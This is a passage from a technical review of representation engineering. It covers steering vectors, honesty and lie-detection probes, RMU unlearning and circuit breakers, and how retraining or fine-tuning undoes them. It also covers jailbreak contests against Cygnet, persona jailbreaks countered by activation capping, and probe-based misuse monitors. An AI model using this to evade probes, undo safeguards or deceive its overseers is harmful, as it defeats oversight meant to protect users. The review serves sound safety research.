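| 1 | (5, 3) | (1, 2) | (4, 1) |
| 2 | (6, 1) | (2, 2) | (4, −1) |
| 3 | (4, 2) | (0, 3) | (4, −1) |
| 4 | (5, 4) | (1, 3) | (4, 1) |

The honest activations average (5, 2.5) and the dishonest ones (1, 2.5), so the difference of means is (4, 0). PCA finds the same direction. After the sign of every other difference is reversed, the differences are (4, 1), (−4, 1), (4, −1) and (−4, −1), which vary much more in the first number than in the second, so v = (1, 0). A new activation of (4, 6) scores 4, and one of (2, 6) scores 2. The two averages score 5 and 1, so a detector with its threshold at the midpoint, 3, would classify (4, 6) as honest and (2, 6) as dishonest.

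PCA can also return the wrong direction. Suppose the second number tracks the length of the text, which is irrelevant, and the four differences are (2, 3), (2, −3), (2, −3) and (2, 3). The difference of means is (2, 0), which still tracks honesty. But the differences now vary more in the second number, so PCA returns (0, 1), a direction for length.

Zou and colleagues reported this kind of failure in their own experiments. They had far fewer examples than an activation has dimensions, and they warned that a small fraction of runs could score well below the published averages. This happened when the randomly sampled texts also differed in some superficial way and PCA picked up that difference instead of the concept.

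### Changing the model's activations

Once researchers have a direction, they can use it to change an activation h into a new activation h′. Zou and colleagues used three operations:

| Operation | Formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | h′ = h + αv | Strengthens the concept, or weakens it if α is negative |
| Piecewise addition | h′ = h + sign(h · v)v | Pushes the activation further in whichever direction it already leans |
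| Projection | h′ = h − (h · v / ‖v‖²)v | Deletes whatever the activation has along v |

With h = (2, 6) and v = (1, 0), adding 4v gives (6, 6), while projection gives (0, 6).

A reading vector pushes every input in the same direction, which may not suit all of them. Zou and colleagues therefore also computed a separate direction for each input, which they called a contrast vector. They ran the input x once with an instruction to be truthful (x⁺) and once with an instruction to be untruthful (x⁻), then subtracted:

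c(x) = h(x⁺) − h(x⁻)

They scaled c(x) and added it to the activations for the original input. Changing an early layer also changes the layers after it, so they altered one layer before computing the contrast vector for the next. The method takes more than three times as much computing as running the model normally.

Low-Rank Representation Adaptation (LoRRA) moves that cost into training. The researchers attach small trainable matrices to the model's attention weights and train them so that the activations of the modified model match a target:

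target(x) = h(x) + αc(x) + βv

loss = ‖h_new(x) − target(x)‖

Here h comes from the original model, whose weights stay fixed, and h_new comes from the modified one. The loss counts only the positions in the response. For honesty, Zou and colleagues set α to 5 and β to 0, so the target used only the contrast vector. They trained for 40 to 80 steps on general instruction data. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, LoRRA does not train the model to produce particular words. After training, developers can merge the matrices into the weights, so the model needs no extra compute to run.

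### Four grades of evidence

Because accurate readings alone do not show that a model uses a direction, Zou and colleagues proposed four kinds of experiment, which support different conclusions:

| Experiment | What researchers do | What success supports |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Predict the concept from the reading, on familiar and new data | The activity accompanies the concept |
| Manipulation | Strengthen or suppress the activity and compare with a baseline | The activity affects behaviour |
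| Termination | Remove the activity and measure the loss of performance | The activity is necessary |
| Recovery | Remove the concept entirely, then restore only this activity | The activity is sufficient |

Most experiments in the 2023 paper were of the first two kinds. In the most informative comparison, the researchers used five methods to compute directions in LLaMA-2-Chat-13B for utility, meaning how pleasant a scenario is for the person in it. Logistic regression, a standard method for training a classifier, gave the most accurate readings, but strengthening or suppressing its direction barely changed what the model wrote. The researchers ran three experiments, omitting recovery, and the difference of means did best across them. They measured the effect of steering indirectly, by having a separate sentiment classifier score the model's continuations of 250 half-finished scenarios.

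Another of the five directions was the activation for "Love" minus the activation for "Hate". It worked well for reading and steering, but removing it caused no noticeable loss of accuracy. This could mean the model does not need the direction, or that other components compensated for its removal, as in the experiments of McGrath and colleagues.

### Reading truthfulness

The best-known results of 2023 come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the version Zou and colleagues used, a model has to choose the one true answer from a list. Standard scoring takes the answer the model assigns the highest probability. The researchers compared this with two alternatives. In the first, they prompted the model to rate the truthfulness of each answer on a scale of seven phrases, which they converted into numbers. In the second, they read the truthfulness direction.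 They repeated the reading with three sources of example texts, one of which was just five examples written by a model.

| Method | LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | LLaMA-2-Chat 13B | LLaMA-2-Chat 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scoring | 31.0% | 35.9% | 29.9% |
| Prompted rating | 32.2% | 50.3% | 59.2% |
| Reading the direction, first source | 55.0% | 49.6% | 65.9% |
| Reading the direction, second source | 58.9% | 53.1% | 69.8% |
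| Reading the direction, third source | 58.2% | 54.2% | 69.8% |

At 70B, the best reading beat standard scoring by 40 points, but the prompted rating is a better baseline because it also uses a prompt about truthfulness. Reading the direction beat that baseline by up to 27 points at 7B and up to 11 at 70B. It had little or no advantage at 13B, where the results ranged from 0.7 points worse to 3.9 points better.

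Zou and colleagues call their method unsupervised. They computed the direction without labels, but used labelled examples to set its sign, because PCA does not determine which end means "true". They also used labels to choose the layer. With the first source of texts, this took 25 labelled questions from another test. The choice of layer made a large difference. For the 13B model and the third source, the layer chosen this way gave 54.2% on TruthfulQA, while the best layer for that test would have given 64.2%.

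On five other question-answering tests, the researchers compared reading with few-shot prompting, in which the prompt includes some solved examples. On OpenbookQA, a science test, accuracy averaged over the three model sizes was 59.2% with reading and 48.4% with prompting. The difference was much smaller on CommonsenseQA, where the averages were 68.7% with reading and 67.9% with prompting, and the 70B model scored higher with prompting (78.5%) than with reading (75.1%).

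They also tested whether a user's hint could mislead the readings, by adding a remark such as "I think the answer is" followed by a suggestion. They concluded that hints affected readings less than prompted ratings, but on TruthfulQA this held only for the 70B model. In the smaller models, readings at the last token lost 16 points (7B) and 12 points (13B), while prompted ratings lost 5 and 11. Reading at a token inside the word "truthfulness" in the template almost eliminated the loss in both models, so a detector's resistance to misleading text can depend on which token it uses.

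Zou and colleagues inferred that the models often give answers that conflict with their own internal concept of truth, and called this dishonesty. The scores show that the activations contain information about truth that standard scoring misses. But a network trained to predict text may, with no intent to deceive, assign high probability to a popular misconception because people often repeat it.

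### Detecting lies and increasing honesty

The researchers tested honesty separately from truthfulness because a model can be honest but mistaken. Their honesty direction distinguished held-out examples with instructions to be honest from those with instructions to be dishonest more than 90% of the time. They then built a lie detector by adding up the readings from the middle 20 layers at each token. In one demonstration, a model played a student who had thrown away the teacher's gradebook and had to report a grade of D−. When the researchers added that the student needed to avoid a bad grade, the model claimed a B+, and the detector's score rose.

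The score also rose when the model merely discussed what might happen if it lied. A similar detector for immorality reacted to the words "use the gun" in harmless text. The researchers acknowledged that such a detector may not reliably track intent, and left a full evaluation of lie detection to later research. These demonstrations suggested that lie detectors were worth developing, but didn't show how often one would miss a lie or raise a false alarm.

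Control was a separate experiment with its own headline number. Instead of reading a direction and choosing the answer with the best score, the researchers changed the model's activations and then applied standard scoring to TruthfulQA:

| LLaMA-2-Chat model | No control | Reading vector | Contrast vector | LoRRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0% | 34.1% | 47.9% | 42.3% |
| 13B | 35.9% | 42.4% | 54.0% | 47.5% |

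The often-quoted gain of 18.1 percentage points, from 35.9% to 54.0% for the 13B model, came from the contrast vector, the most compute-intensive method. A fixed reading vector, which is what people usually mean by steering, added 6.5 points. Telling the model to be more truthful did not help under standard scoring. The contrast vector's 54.0% is only 3.7 points above what the same model scored when the researchers prompted it to rate the answers.

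### Effects that reverse on some inputs

Average scores like these can hide inputs where steering does harm. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked at individual inputs in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them about a model's personality or risky behaviour, and two chat models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. For each dataset, they computed a difference of means, added it at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured how the model's preference for the target answer changed.

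For every behaviour they tested, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on some inputs, and on several datasets it did so for almost half. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the measurement on 36 datasets with the smaller model. They found that steering had the opposite effect on about a third of all inputs, ranging from 3% on the best dataset to 50% on the worst.

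Part of the problem was that the vectors had captured more than the intended concept. Tan and colleagues randomised whether the target answer was option A or option B so that the training data favoured neither letter, but the letter still affected the results. On a dataset about accepting correction from humans, the model was easier to steer when the target was B, and on one about self-awareness, it was easier to steer when the target was A.

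The results for changed prompts were more encouraging. Tan and colleagues extracted vectors with one prompt and applied them after adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Steering generally still worked on the datasets where it had worked well under the original prompt, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.69 for the other. But vectors carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. They carried over less well when steering had to produce behaviour that the model did not already show, which is what developers usually want from it.

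Braun and colleagues also wrote the training prompts in seven different ways. The resulting vectors sometimes pointed in almost unrelated directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07. No type of prompt clearly did better than the others. It may therefore be misleading to speak of "the" direction for a behaviour.

Other steering techniques have had similar problems. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods that do not use concept directions from contrastive pairs. Earlier researchers had tried each method on only a few models. This study used up to 36 models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and found that many showed no improvement and some got worse.

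### Predicting when steering will work

Braun and colleagues found that a vector is more likely to be reliable when the differences within individual pairs point roughly the same way, and when the activations with and without the behaviour form separate clusters along the vector. In a later master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), Braun argued that steering fails when the representation of a behaviour is too complicated for a single straight direction to capture.

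Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested the idea on six newer models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and 38 datasets. Their best predictor compares the distance between the two averages with the spread around them:

separation = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖² / (total variance with the behaviour + total variance without it)

Separation had a correlation of 0.76 with the average effect of steering, so it accounted for a little over half the variation. To find out why, they built artificial activations with a known true direction. When separation was high in these activations, the difference of means lay close to the true direction. Developers can compute separation before steering, but it predicts which datasets will work on average, not which inputs will go wrong.

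Almost all of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and from models far smaller than frontier models. But according to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026), Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic studied a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found directions for 171 emotion concepts that affected its behaviour.

### Why the best probe may steer badly

The 2023 experiment on utility had already shown that a direction can be excellent for reading and nearly useless for steering. The two-number example helps explain why. Suppose the difference of means is still (4, 0), but the topic of each text now adds the same random amount, with variance 4, to both numbers. The first number also has its own noise, with variance 1.

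The first number alone is unreliable because honest and dishonest texts differ by 4 on average, but topic and noise together spread each group by about 2.2. Subtracting the second number, which tracks topic, reduces the spread to 1 and leaves the average difference at 4. If the variation follows a normal distribution, a random honest text outscores a random dishonest one 90% of the time with the first number alone, and 99.8% of the time after the subtraction. The best probe is therefore the direction (1, −1). But a step of length 4 in that direction raises the first number by only 2.8. It also lowers the second number by 2.8, which has no effect on honesty because the probe uses that number only to cancel the topic.

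Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied this trade-off in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They computed a series of directions:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Σ describes how activations vary among texts of the same class, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, w cancels that variation, as (1, −1) does in the example. When λ is very large, w is the difference of means. For a fair comparison, Sadeghi and Becker set the strength of each direction so that all disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences equally.

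The best direction for reading differed from the best one for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. At the main layer in each model, the best probes ranked a random pair of texts correctly 96 to 98% of the time, compared with 60 to 89% for the difference of means. But for truthfulness, steering with the best probe changed the model's answers only 21 to 64% as much as steering with the difference of means.

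The results for sentiment were less clear. The best probe's direction steered the model about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two steered it better than either. Much of that advantage disappeared when the researchers used matching texts for reading and steering.

The effect of steering depends on the layer as well as the direction. Billa trained a classifier that was more than 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, yet steering at the early layers had no effect. He proposed a different check, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer and counts how often the correct next word ranks first. Across 24 simple concepts and five models, this count had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the effect of steering. Part of the correlation comes from concepts that scored near zero on both measures, and without them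 it fell to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models. The check applies only to single-token answers.

In Billa's experiments with factual concepts, steering worked only in the late layers. When he steered Gemma towards Paris at layer 22 of 26, it completed "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Steering at the middle layer had no effect. By contrast, *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), a study of models that handle several kinds of input, found that steering tends to work best before the layer where probes are most accurate, though one model was an exception. A developer who steers at the layer where a probe is most accurate may therefore choose the wrong layer.

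### Changing a judgement without changing behaviour

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared reading and steering in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three concepts closer to safety: deception, sycophancy, and whether a situation has high stakes. For deception and high stakes, logistic regression was best at reading unfamiliar data and the difference of means was best at steering. The pattern reversed for sycophancy, perhaps because averaging over the whole reply diluted the difference between the sycophantic and candid replies, which shared a template and differed mainly in the final word.

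Their deception probes' scores depended heavily on the test. On scenarios built like the training data, where only the system prompt made an answer deceptive, four of the five probes correctly ranked a random pair of deceptive and honest answers more than 95% of the time. On role-play scenarios, where the answers themselves differed, the best probe scored 71%. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reached 96% on the same role-play scenarios with a 70-billion-parameter model, so model size may explain part of the shortfall.

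Bajwa and Poesio steered a model's activations on a transcript and asked it whether the transcript showed the behaviour. They also let the steered model write a reply, which another model scored from 1 to 10. On real conversations, strong steering towards "high stakes" moved the model's judgement by 1.34 times the normal gap between low-stakes and high-stakes transcripts, but raised the score for its replies only from 1.67 to 2.38. On conversations like those in the training data, the same method raised the reply score from 4.08 to 7.54. Each score is an average over 24 replies, and nobody checked the scoring model against human raters. Still, the result suggests that multiple-choice tests such as TruthfulQA may not show how steering affects what a model writes, because they only measure its preference among listed answers.

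Sadeghi and Becker did test written answers, using factual questions to which the models could reply "I don't know". Steering towards "unknown" made the three models 18 to 44 percentage points more likely to abstain on questions where their wrong answers varied from one attempt to the next, and the models lost few correct answers. Random directions with the same side effect added only 1 to 9 points, so most of the increase came from the "unknown" direction itself. But where a model kept repeating the same wrong answer, steering raised abstention by only 2 to 5 points.

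## Safeguards built by training or steering representations

Hendrycks and Hiscott listed four top-down successes on AI Frontiers: greater honesty, unlearning, resistance to attacks and the editing of values. The evidence for greater honesty comes mainly from the 2023 experiments with TruthfulQA. The other three successes correspond to three later papers, all with Hendrycks as last author. In these papers, the researchers retrained the model to build the change into its weights, rather than only adding a steering vector while the model runs.

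### Unlearning dangerous knowledge

Machine unlearning alters a trained model to remove some of its knowledge. It could protect better than training a model to refuse, because an attacker who tricks the model into answering gains little if the model no longer knows the answer. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of hazardous knowledge and a method for removing it, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU).

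The test, WMDP, has several thousand multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, which experts wrote at a cost of more than $200,000. The questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous kind, such as its precursors and components, because a public list of dangerous questions would help attackers.

To apply RMU, researchers collect hazardous text, such as biology papers related to the questions, and ordinary text from Wikipedia. They choose a layer and draw a random vector u, which stays fixed. They then train the model to reduce two losses at that layer, each averaged over the tokens t of the text:

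forget loss = ‖h_new(t) − c·u‖², on hazardous text

retain loss = ‖h_new(t) − h(t)‖², on ordinary text

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

Here h is the original model's activation, h_new is the modified model's, c sets the length of the target vector, and α sets the weight of the retain loss. On hazardous text, the forget loss pushes every activation towards the same long, meaningless vector, which later layers cannot use. The retain loss keeps activations on ordinary text close to their original values. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* attributes the modified model's wrong or nonsensical answers to reduced confidence in its next-token predictions.

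Li and colleagues credited representation engineering as their inspiration for RMU, which uses only part of that approach. The researchers choose a subject, as in other top-down work, but do not look for the direction that represents it. They overwrite the activations that hazardous texts produce by pushing them towards a random direction.

The immediate results were strong. A model that guesses scores 25% on WMDP, and RMU brought three open models most of the way down to that level:

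| Model | Biosecurity questions | Cybersecurity questions | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

RMU also clearly beat three earlier unlearning methods on Zephyr. Of the three, the one that removed the most biosecurity knowledge still left the model with 43.8% accuracy, and it reduced the model's score on a conversation test from 7.33 to 1.43. RMU reduced that score only to 7.10.

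General knowledge dropped only slightly, but knowledge of subjects close to the hazardous ones dropped more. Zephyr kept its knowledge of college biology and computer science but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which students and defenders need. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) later reports that a single word from the hazardous texts can disrupt the model's answer to a harmless question.

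### How long the removal lasts

Li and colleagues had some evidence that the knowledge was gone, not hidden. Linear probes trained on the unlearned models' activations answered the hazardous questions only slightly better than chance. An automated attack extracted answers to two sample questions from the original Yi models in fewer than 50 steps, but it still produced gibberish from the unlearned ones after 2,500. But the researchers suspected that RMU might obscure knowledge more than remove it, since it altered only three layers.

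Later work supports that suspicion. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) reports that retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy in the Zephyr model that Li and colleagues had released. A forum post about the same model is titled *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow*. The failure of the linear probes was therefore weak evidence that the knowledge was gone, because a probe can miss information that a little training makes usable again.

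The most demanding comparison is with filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which requires no interpretability. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model treated with RMU caught up with an untreated model on the forgotten subject within 50 steps of further training, while a model trained on strictly filtered data took 350. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found filtered models more than ten times as resistant to tampering as models with the best safeguards added after training, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that RMU's disadvantage grew with model size. In *DETER* (2026), researchers filtered the data and also suppressed learning of the subject throughout pretraining, which made the knowledge more than twice as hard to restore as either filtering alone or RMU did.

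RMU still has the practical advantage that developers can apply it to a finished model, whereas filtering requires them to decide what is dangerous before the main training run.

How much the retraining results matter also depends on who has the weights. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so RMU offers little protection there against a determined user. Li and colleagues instead had in mind a company that keeps the weights and lets customers use the model through an interface. If customers can fine-tune the model, the company can apply RMU afterward, before serving the result.

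Fine-tuning a model after applying RMU can undo most of RMU's effect. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a model that RMU had reduced to 37.4% on the biosecurity questions. After standard fine-tuning, which developers use to improve a model, it scored 82.0%. The original model scored 84.5% after the same training. A company that relied on RMU would therefore have to apply it last and test the model again after every update.

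Li and colleagues suggested that providers could offer an unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, such as virologists. They name no developer that had done this, and the later evidence on RMU comes from experiments, not products.

### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, addressed jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse at the start of its reply. If an attacker gets past that point, the model tends to continue with the harmful answer. The researchers wanted to interrupt the model at any point in such an answer, whatever the prompt.

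The name is misleading in a report on circuits, because the researchers did not trace any. It refers to the household circuit breaker, which cuts off the current when something goes wrong, and the researchers also described their method as "short-circuiting" harmful processes. They contrasted it with earlier bottom-up attempts to remove harmful circuits, which they considered insufficient. One of those attempts, by Maximilian Li and colleagues in 2023, was confusingly titled *Circuit Breaking*.

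The method, representation rerouting, builds on LoRRA, the training procedure from the 2023 paper. It uses two losses, where cos is the cosine similarity between the original and the modified activation:

rerouting loss = ReLU(cos(h, h_new)), on harmful text

retain loss = ‖h_new − h‖, on ordinary text

The rerouting loss is zero once the two activations are at right angles. If the original activation is (3, 4), a new activation of (4, 3) has a cosine similarity of 0.96 and a high loss, while (4, −3) has a similarity of 0 and no loss. The ReLU stops training from pushing the new activation past a right angle, towards the opposite direction. Unlike RMU, which trains activations towards a set target, rerouting only trains them away from their original direction. At the start of training only the rerouting loss counts, and by the end the two losses have equal weight.

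The training text matters as much as the losses. A model that refuses well rarely produces the harmful activations the researchers need, so they trained on harmful replies with the requests removed. To keep the model useful, they also trained it to preserve its activations on ordinary conversations, harmless requests that sound dangerous and, for Llama, refusals.

Zou and colleagues tested two small open models on a standard set of harmful requests. The averages below cover the plain requests and nine kinds of attack, none of which they had used in training.

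| Model | Harmful requests it complied with, no attack | Average over ten settings | Conversation score (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 57.8% | 76.7% | 7.60 |
| Mistral-7B, adversarially trained | 16.5% | 31.7% | 6.00 |
| Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | 4.9% | 9.8% | 7.53 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.4% | 38.1% | 8.05 |
| Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers | 1.2% | 3.8% | 8.00 |
| Cygnet (based on Llama-3-8B) | 0.0% | 0.8% | 8.21 |

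Circuit breakers beat adversarial training, a serious baseline in which a model is trained on examples of attacks, in eight of the ten settings. One of the two exceptions was the attack used to train the baseline model. Circuit breakers also reduced harmful compliance by more than 80% in a model that calls software tools and in a model that processes images, which was attacked with altered pictures.

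The paper also reports that unnecessary refusals in real user conversations rose from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral. The protection depended on how closely the harms in training resembled those in the test. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, carried over to other harms better than training on cybercrime did. This suggests that the method did not find a single representation of harm that covers every case. The researchers limited their claims about conversation to single exchanges, so the results do not establish how the method performs when a user works towards a harmful answer over many turns.

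They also compared circuit breakers with probes, a simpler representation engineering tool. They trained the probes on the same texts and replaced the reply with a refusal whenever a probe flagged a token as harmful. With false-alarm rates matched and results averaged over five settings, a linear probe reduced Mistral's compliance from 80.6% to 19.0% and Llama's from 32.6% to 9.0%. Circuit breakers reduced them to 11.2% and 3.1%. The probe achieved most of the benefit without changing the model's weights, but the attackers did not know about it and did not try to evade it.

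Later evaluations were less favourable than the original. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) concluded that the original paper may have overestimated the robustness of circuit breakers.

### Cygnet in public

Circuit breakers are the only safeguard in this group with a clear record of commercial release. Zou's company, Gray Swan AI, launched in July 2024 with Cygnet as one of its two products. Gray Swan's *Embrace the Future of Secure AI with Cygnet* offers the model through a free chat page, a paid API and installation on a customer's own machines, and describes it as a demonstration of the company's approach. The launch statement (Gray Swan, 2024) called it an "illustration" of a model tuned for safety. Neither page names a customer. Cygnet passes the reliance test because a developer put the technique into a product, but it passes only weakly because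 the developer was the inventors' own company and the model was small.

Gray Swan also invited the public to attack its models. Its *Latest News* lists a Jailbreaking Championship in August 2024 with $40,000 in bounties. In October, while the company's contest was still running, Zou reported that contestants had broken every non-Cygnet model in the field of 25 within about an hour. Some Cygnet models were still unbroken after a month. Contestants had broken one, but Zou described the harm in its output as borderline because they had mostly got the model to repeat words they supplied.

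This is better evidence than a fixed list of test prompts, because the contestants could adapt and had money to gain. But it is limited evidence for representation engineering, partly because the account comes from the company that built the winning models and ran the contest. Contestants could only send prompts and read replies, and Zou expected that someone with access to the weights could probably get round the protection. Cygnet also combines circuit breakers with other techniques, so its record cannot show how much the circuit breakers contributed. The table above gives some idea of their contribution, since circuit breakers alone reduced Llama's average from 38.1% to 3.8%, and the full Cygnet recipe reduced it to 0.8%.

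Circuit breakers may also be more useful as one layer of protection than as the only one. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtering was far more resistant to tampering than safeguards added after training, but also that filtering worked well when combined with such safeguards, including circuit breakers.

### Editing a model's values

The claim that representation engineering can edit an AI's values appears to refer to work by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked whether a language model's preferences are consistent enough to describe with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number so that preferred outcomes have higher numbers. They presented models with pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked which they would prefer. They repeated each question with the options in both orders and fitted this formula to the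 answers:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and Φ converts the scaled difference into a probability using the normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0, and both have a variance of 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. The formula fitted larger models better, and their preferences were rarely circular. The largest models preferred x to y, y to z and z to x in fewer than 1% of sampled triples.

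Some of the preferences were troubling, including political bias and valuing some human lives more than others. To change them, the researchers simulated a citizens' assembly. They created citizen profiles from US census data, had a language model answer the preference questions as each citizen would, and recorded the distribution of answers. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to match that distribution. Its agreement with the assembly's majority on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political bias visibly decreased.

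The researchers used supervised fine-tuning, the standard method of training a model on examples of the desired output. They did not set a target for the model's activations, add a steering vector or use a concept direction to make the change. The paper has some connection to representation engineering because it includes a section on how models represent utility internally. But for the editing itself, Mazeika and colleagues mention representation engineering as a method that future researchers might use. If this is the result that Hendrycks and Hiscott had in mind, it should not count as an achievement of representation engineering.

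This is a modest safety result, however it is classified. The assembly consisted of simulated people, the test involved choosing between listed outcomes, and the edited model was small. The researchers described the technique as a simple baseline and reported no deployment.

### Persona vectors

Two further lines of work, which the 2025 essay does not list, are closer to the original idea of a concept direction. Both concern a model's persona, the character it presents to users. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the method. A researcher supplies only a plain-language description of a trait. An automated procedure produces replies with and without the trait, and the persona vector is the difference of means between the two groups.

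Developers could use a persona vector to monitor or suppress the trait it represents. Suppression could help when fine-tuning for another purpose has accidentally shifted the model's character. Like other directions found this way, a persona vector may steer some replies the wrong way. The textbook's statement that persona steering "could be a method" for correcting unwanted shifts describes a possible use, not an actual deployment.

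### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used a similar method to locate the helpful character that developers train a chatbot to play. They asked three open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each role they collected 1,200 replies, discarded those where the model had not taken on the role, and averaged the activations of the rest. To get the Assistant Axis, they took the model's average activation when it replied as its usual self and subtracted the average over the roles it had fully adopted.

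When the researchers ran PCA on the role averages, the main direction of variation was close to this axis in all three models, with roles such as evaluator and consultant at one end and fantastical characters at the other. The axis therefore seems to reflect something the models share, and not just the researchers' choice of what to subtract.

Models drifted along the axis during conversations even when no one tried to move them. In simulated conversations, they stayed close to the Assistant end when the topic was coding or writing, but moved away when users discussed emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. The further a model was from the Assistant end after one exchange, the more often it answered a harmful request in the next. The correlations were moderate, at 0.39 to 0.52, and left most of the variation unexplained. The axis measures departure from the model's usual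 character, which is a risk factor for harm but not harm itself. For example, the angel and demon personas are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

To stop the drift, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which sets a minimum for how far an activation extends along the axis:

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum. Suppose v = (1, 0) and τ = 3. An activation of (4, 6) exceeds the minimum, so it stays the same. An activation of (2, 6) falls short by 1, so it becomes (3, 6). Ordinary steering would shift both activations, but capping changes a model only when it has drifted, which should reduce side effects. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the values in their data, close to the average for the model's usual character, and applied the cap at 8 of 64 layers in one model and 16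 of 80 in another.

They tested it on 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, which instruct a model to play a character who would comply with harmful requests. Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded 65 to 89% of the time across the three models, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% for the same requests without a persona. In the two models where they tested capping, it cut the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

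A 60% cut is large for a method that requires no retraining, but a quarter to a third of such attacks would still succeed. The researchers compared many combinations of layers and thresholds on these tests and reported the best, so the figure may be somewhat too high. They then checked the chosen settings in individual conversations. In one, a simulated user in distress gradually drew Llama into encouraging suicidal thoughts, and capping made the replies less harmful.

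Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic, but they tested capping on open models and presented it as a promising method, not as part of a product. Developers have used steering in pre-release audits, where it helps them test the model but does not protect users.

Anyone who wanted to deploy capping would have to calibrate it for more than English. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) examined one of the same models, Qwen3-32B, and found that thresholds set on English conversations do not transfer to other languages. If a model's normal activations in some language lie below the English minimum, capping will alter replies that need no correction. If they lie well above it, the model could drift a long way before the cap takes effect.

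## Activation probes as monitors in deployed systems

Steering and capping change a model's activations, whereas a probe only measures them, so it can run alongside a model without altering its output. In January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published a design for using probes to catch misuse of their commercial models. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of safety papers, noted how similar the designs were, although the companies had worked independently. In both, a probe that needs little compute screens every conversation, and a language model examines the doubtful ones. Both designs are top-down work, but whether they should be credited to representation engineering is a separate question.

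### Why a probe costs so little

A company can screen conversations by running a second language model over each one, but this is expensive. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025) that screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a smaller Anthropic model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet.

A probe avoids most of that work because the model has already computed the activations while processing the conversation. The probe only multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, which needs 2 × 46 layers × 4,096 activations, or about 377,000 operations per token. The much smaller Gemma 3 4B, used as a separate classifier, would need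 about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

Early tests suggested that probes were also accurate enough to be useful. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes detected requests for bioweapons information about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the guarded model. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, probes on a 70-billion-parameter model performed about as well on unfamiliar data as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. But the attackers in the bioweapons test had targeted other classifiers, so the test did not measure how well probes would work against someone trying to evade them.

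### Scoring a conversation token by token

Anthropic's newer probe estimates, at each token t, the probability that an exchange is harmful:

zₜ = w · hₜ + b

pₜ = σ(zₜ)

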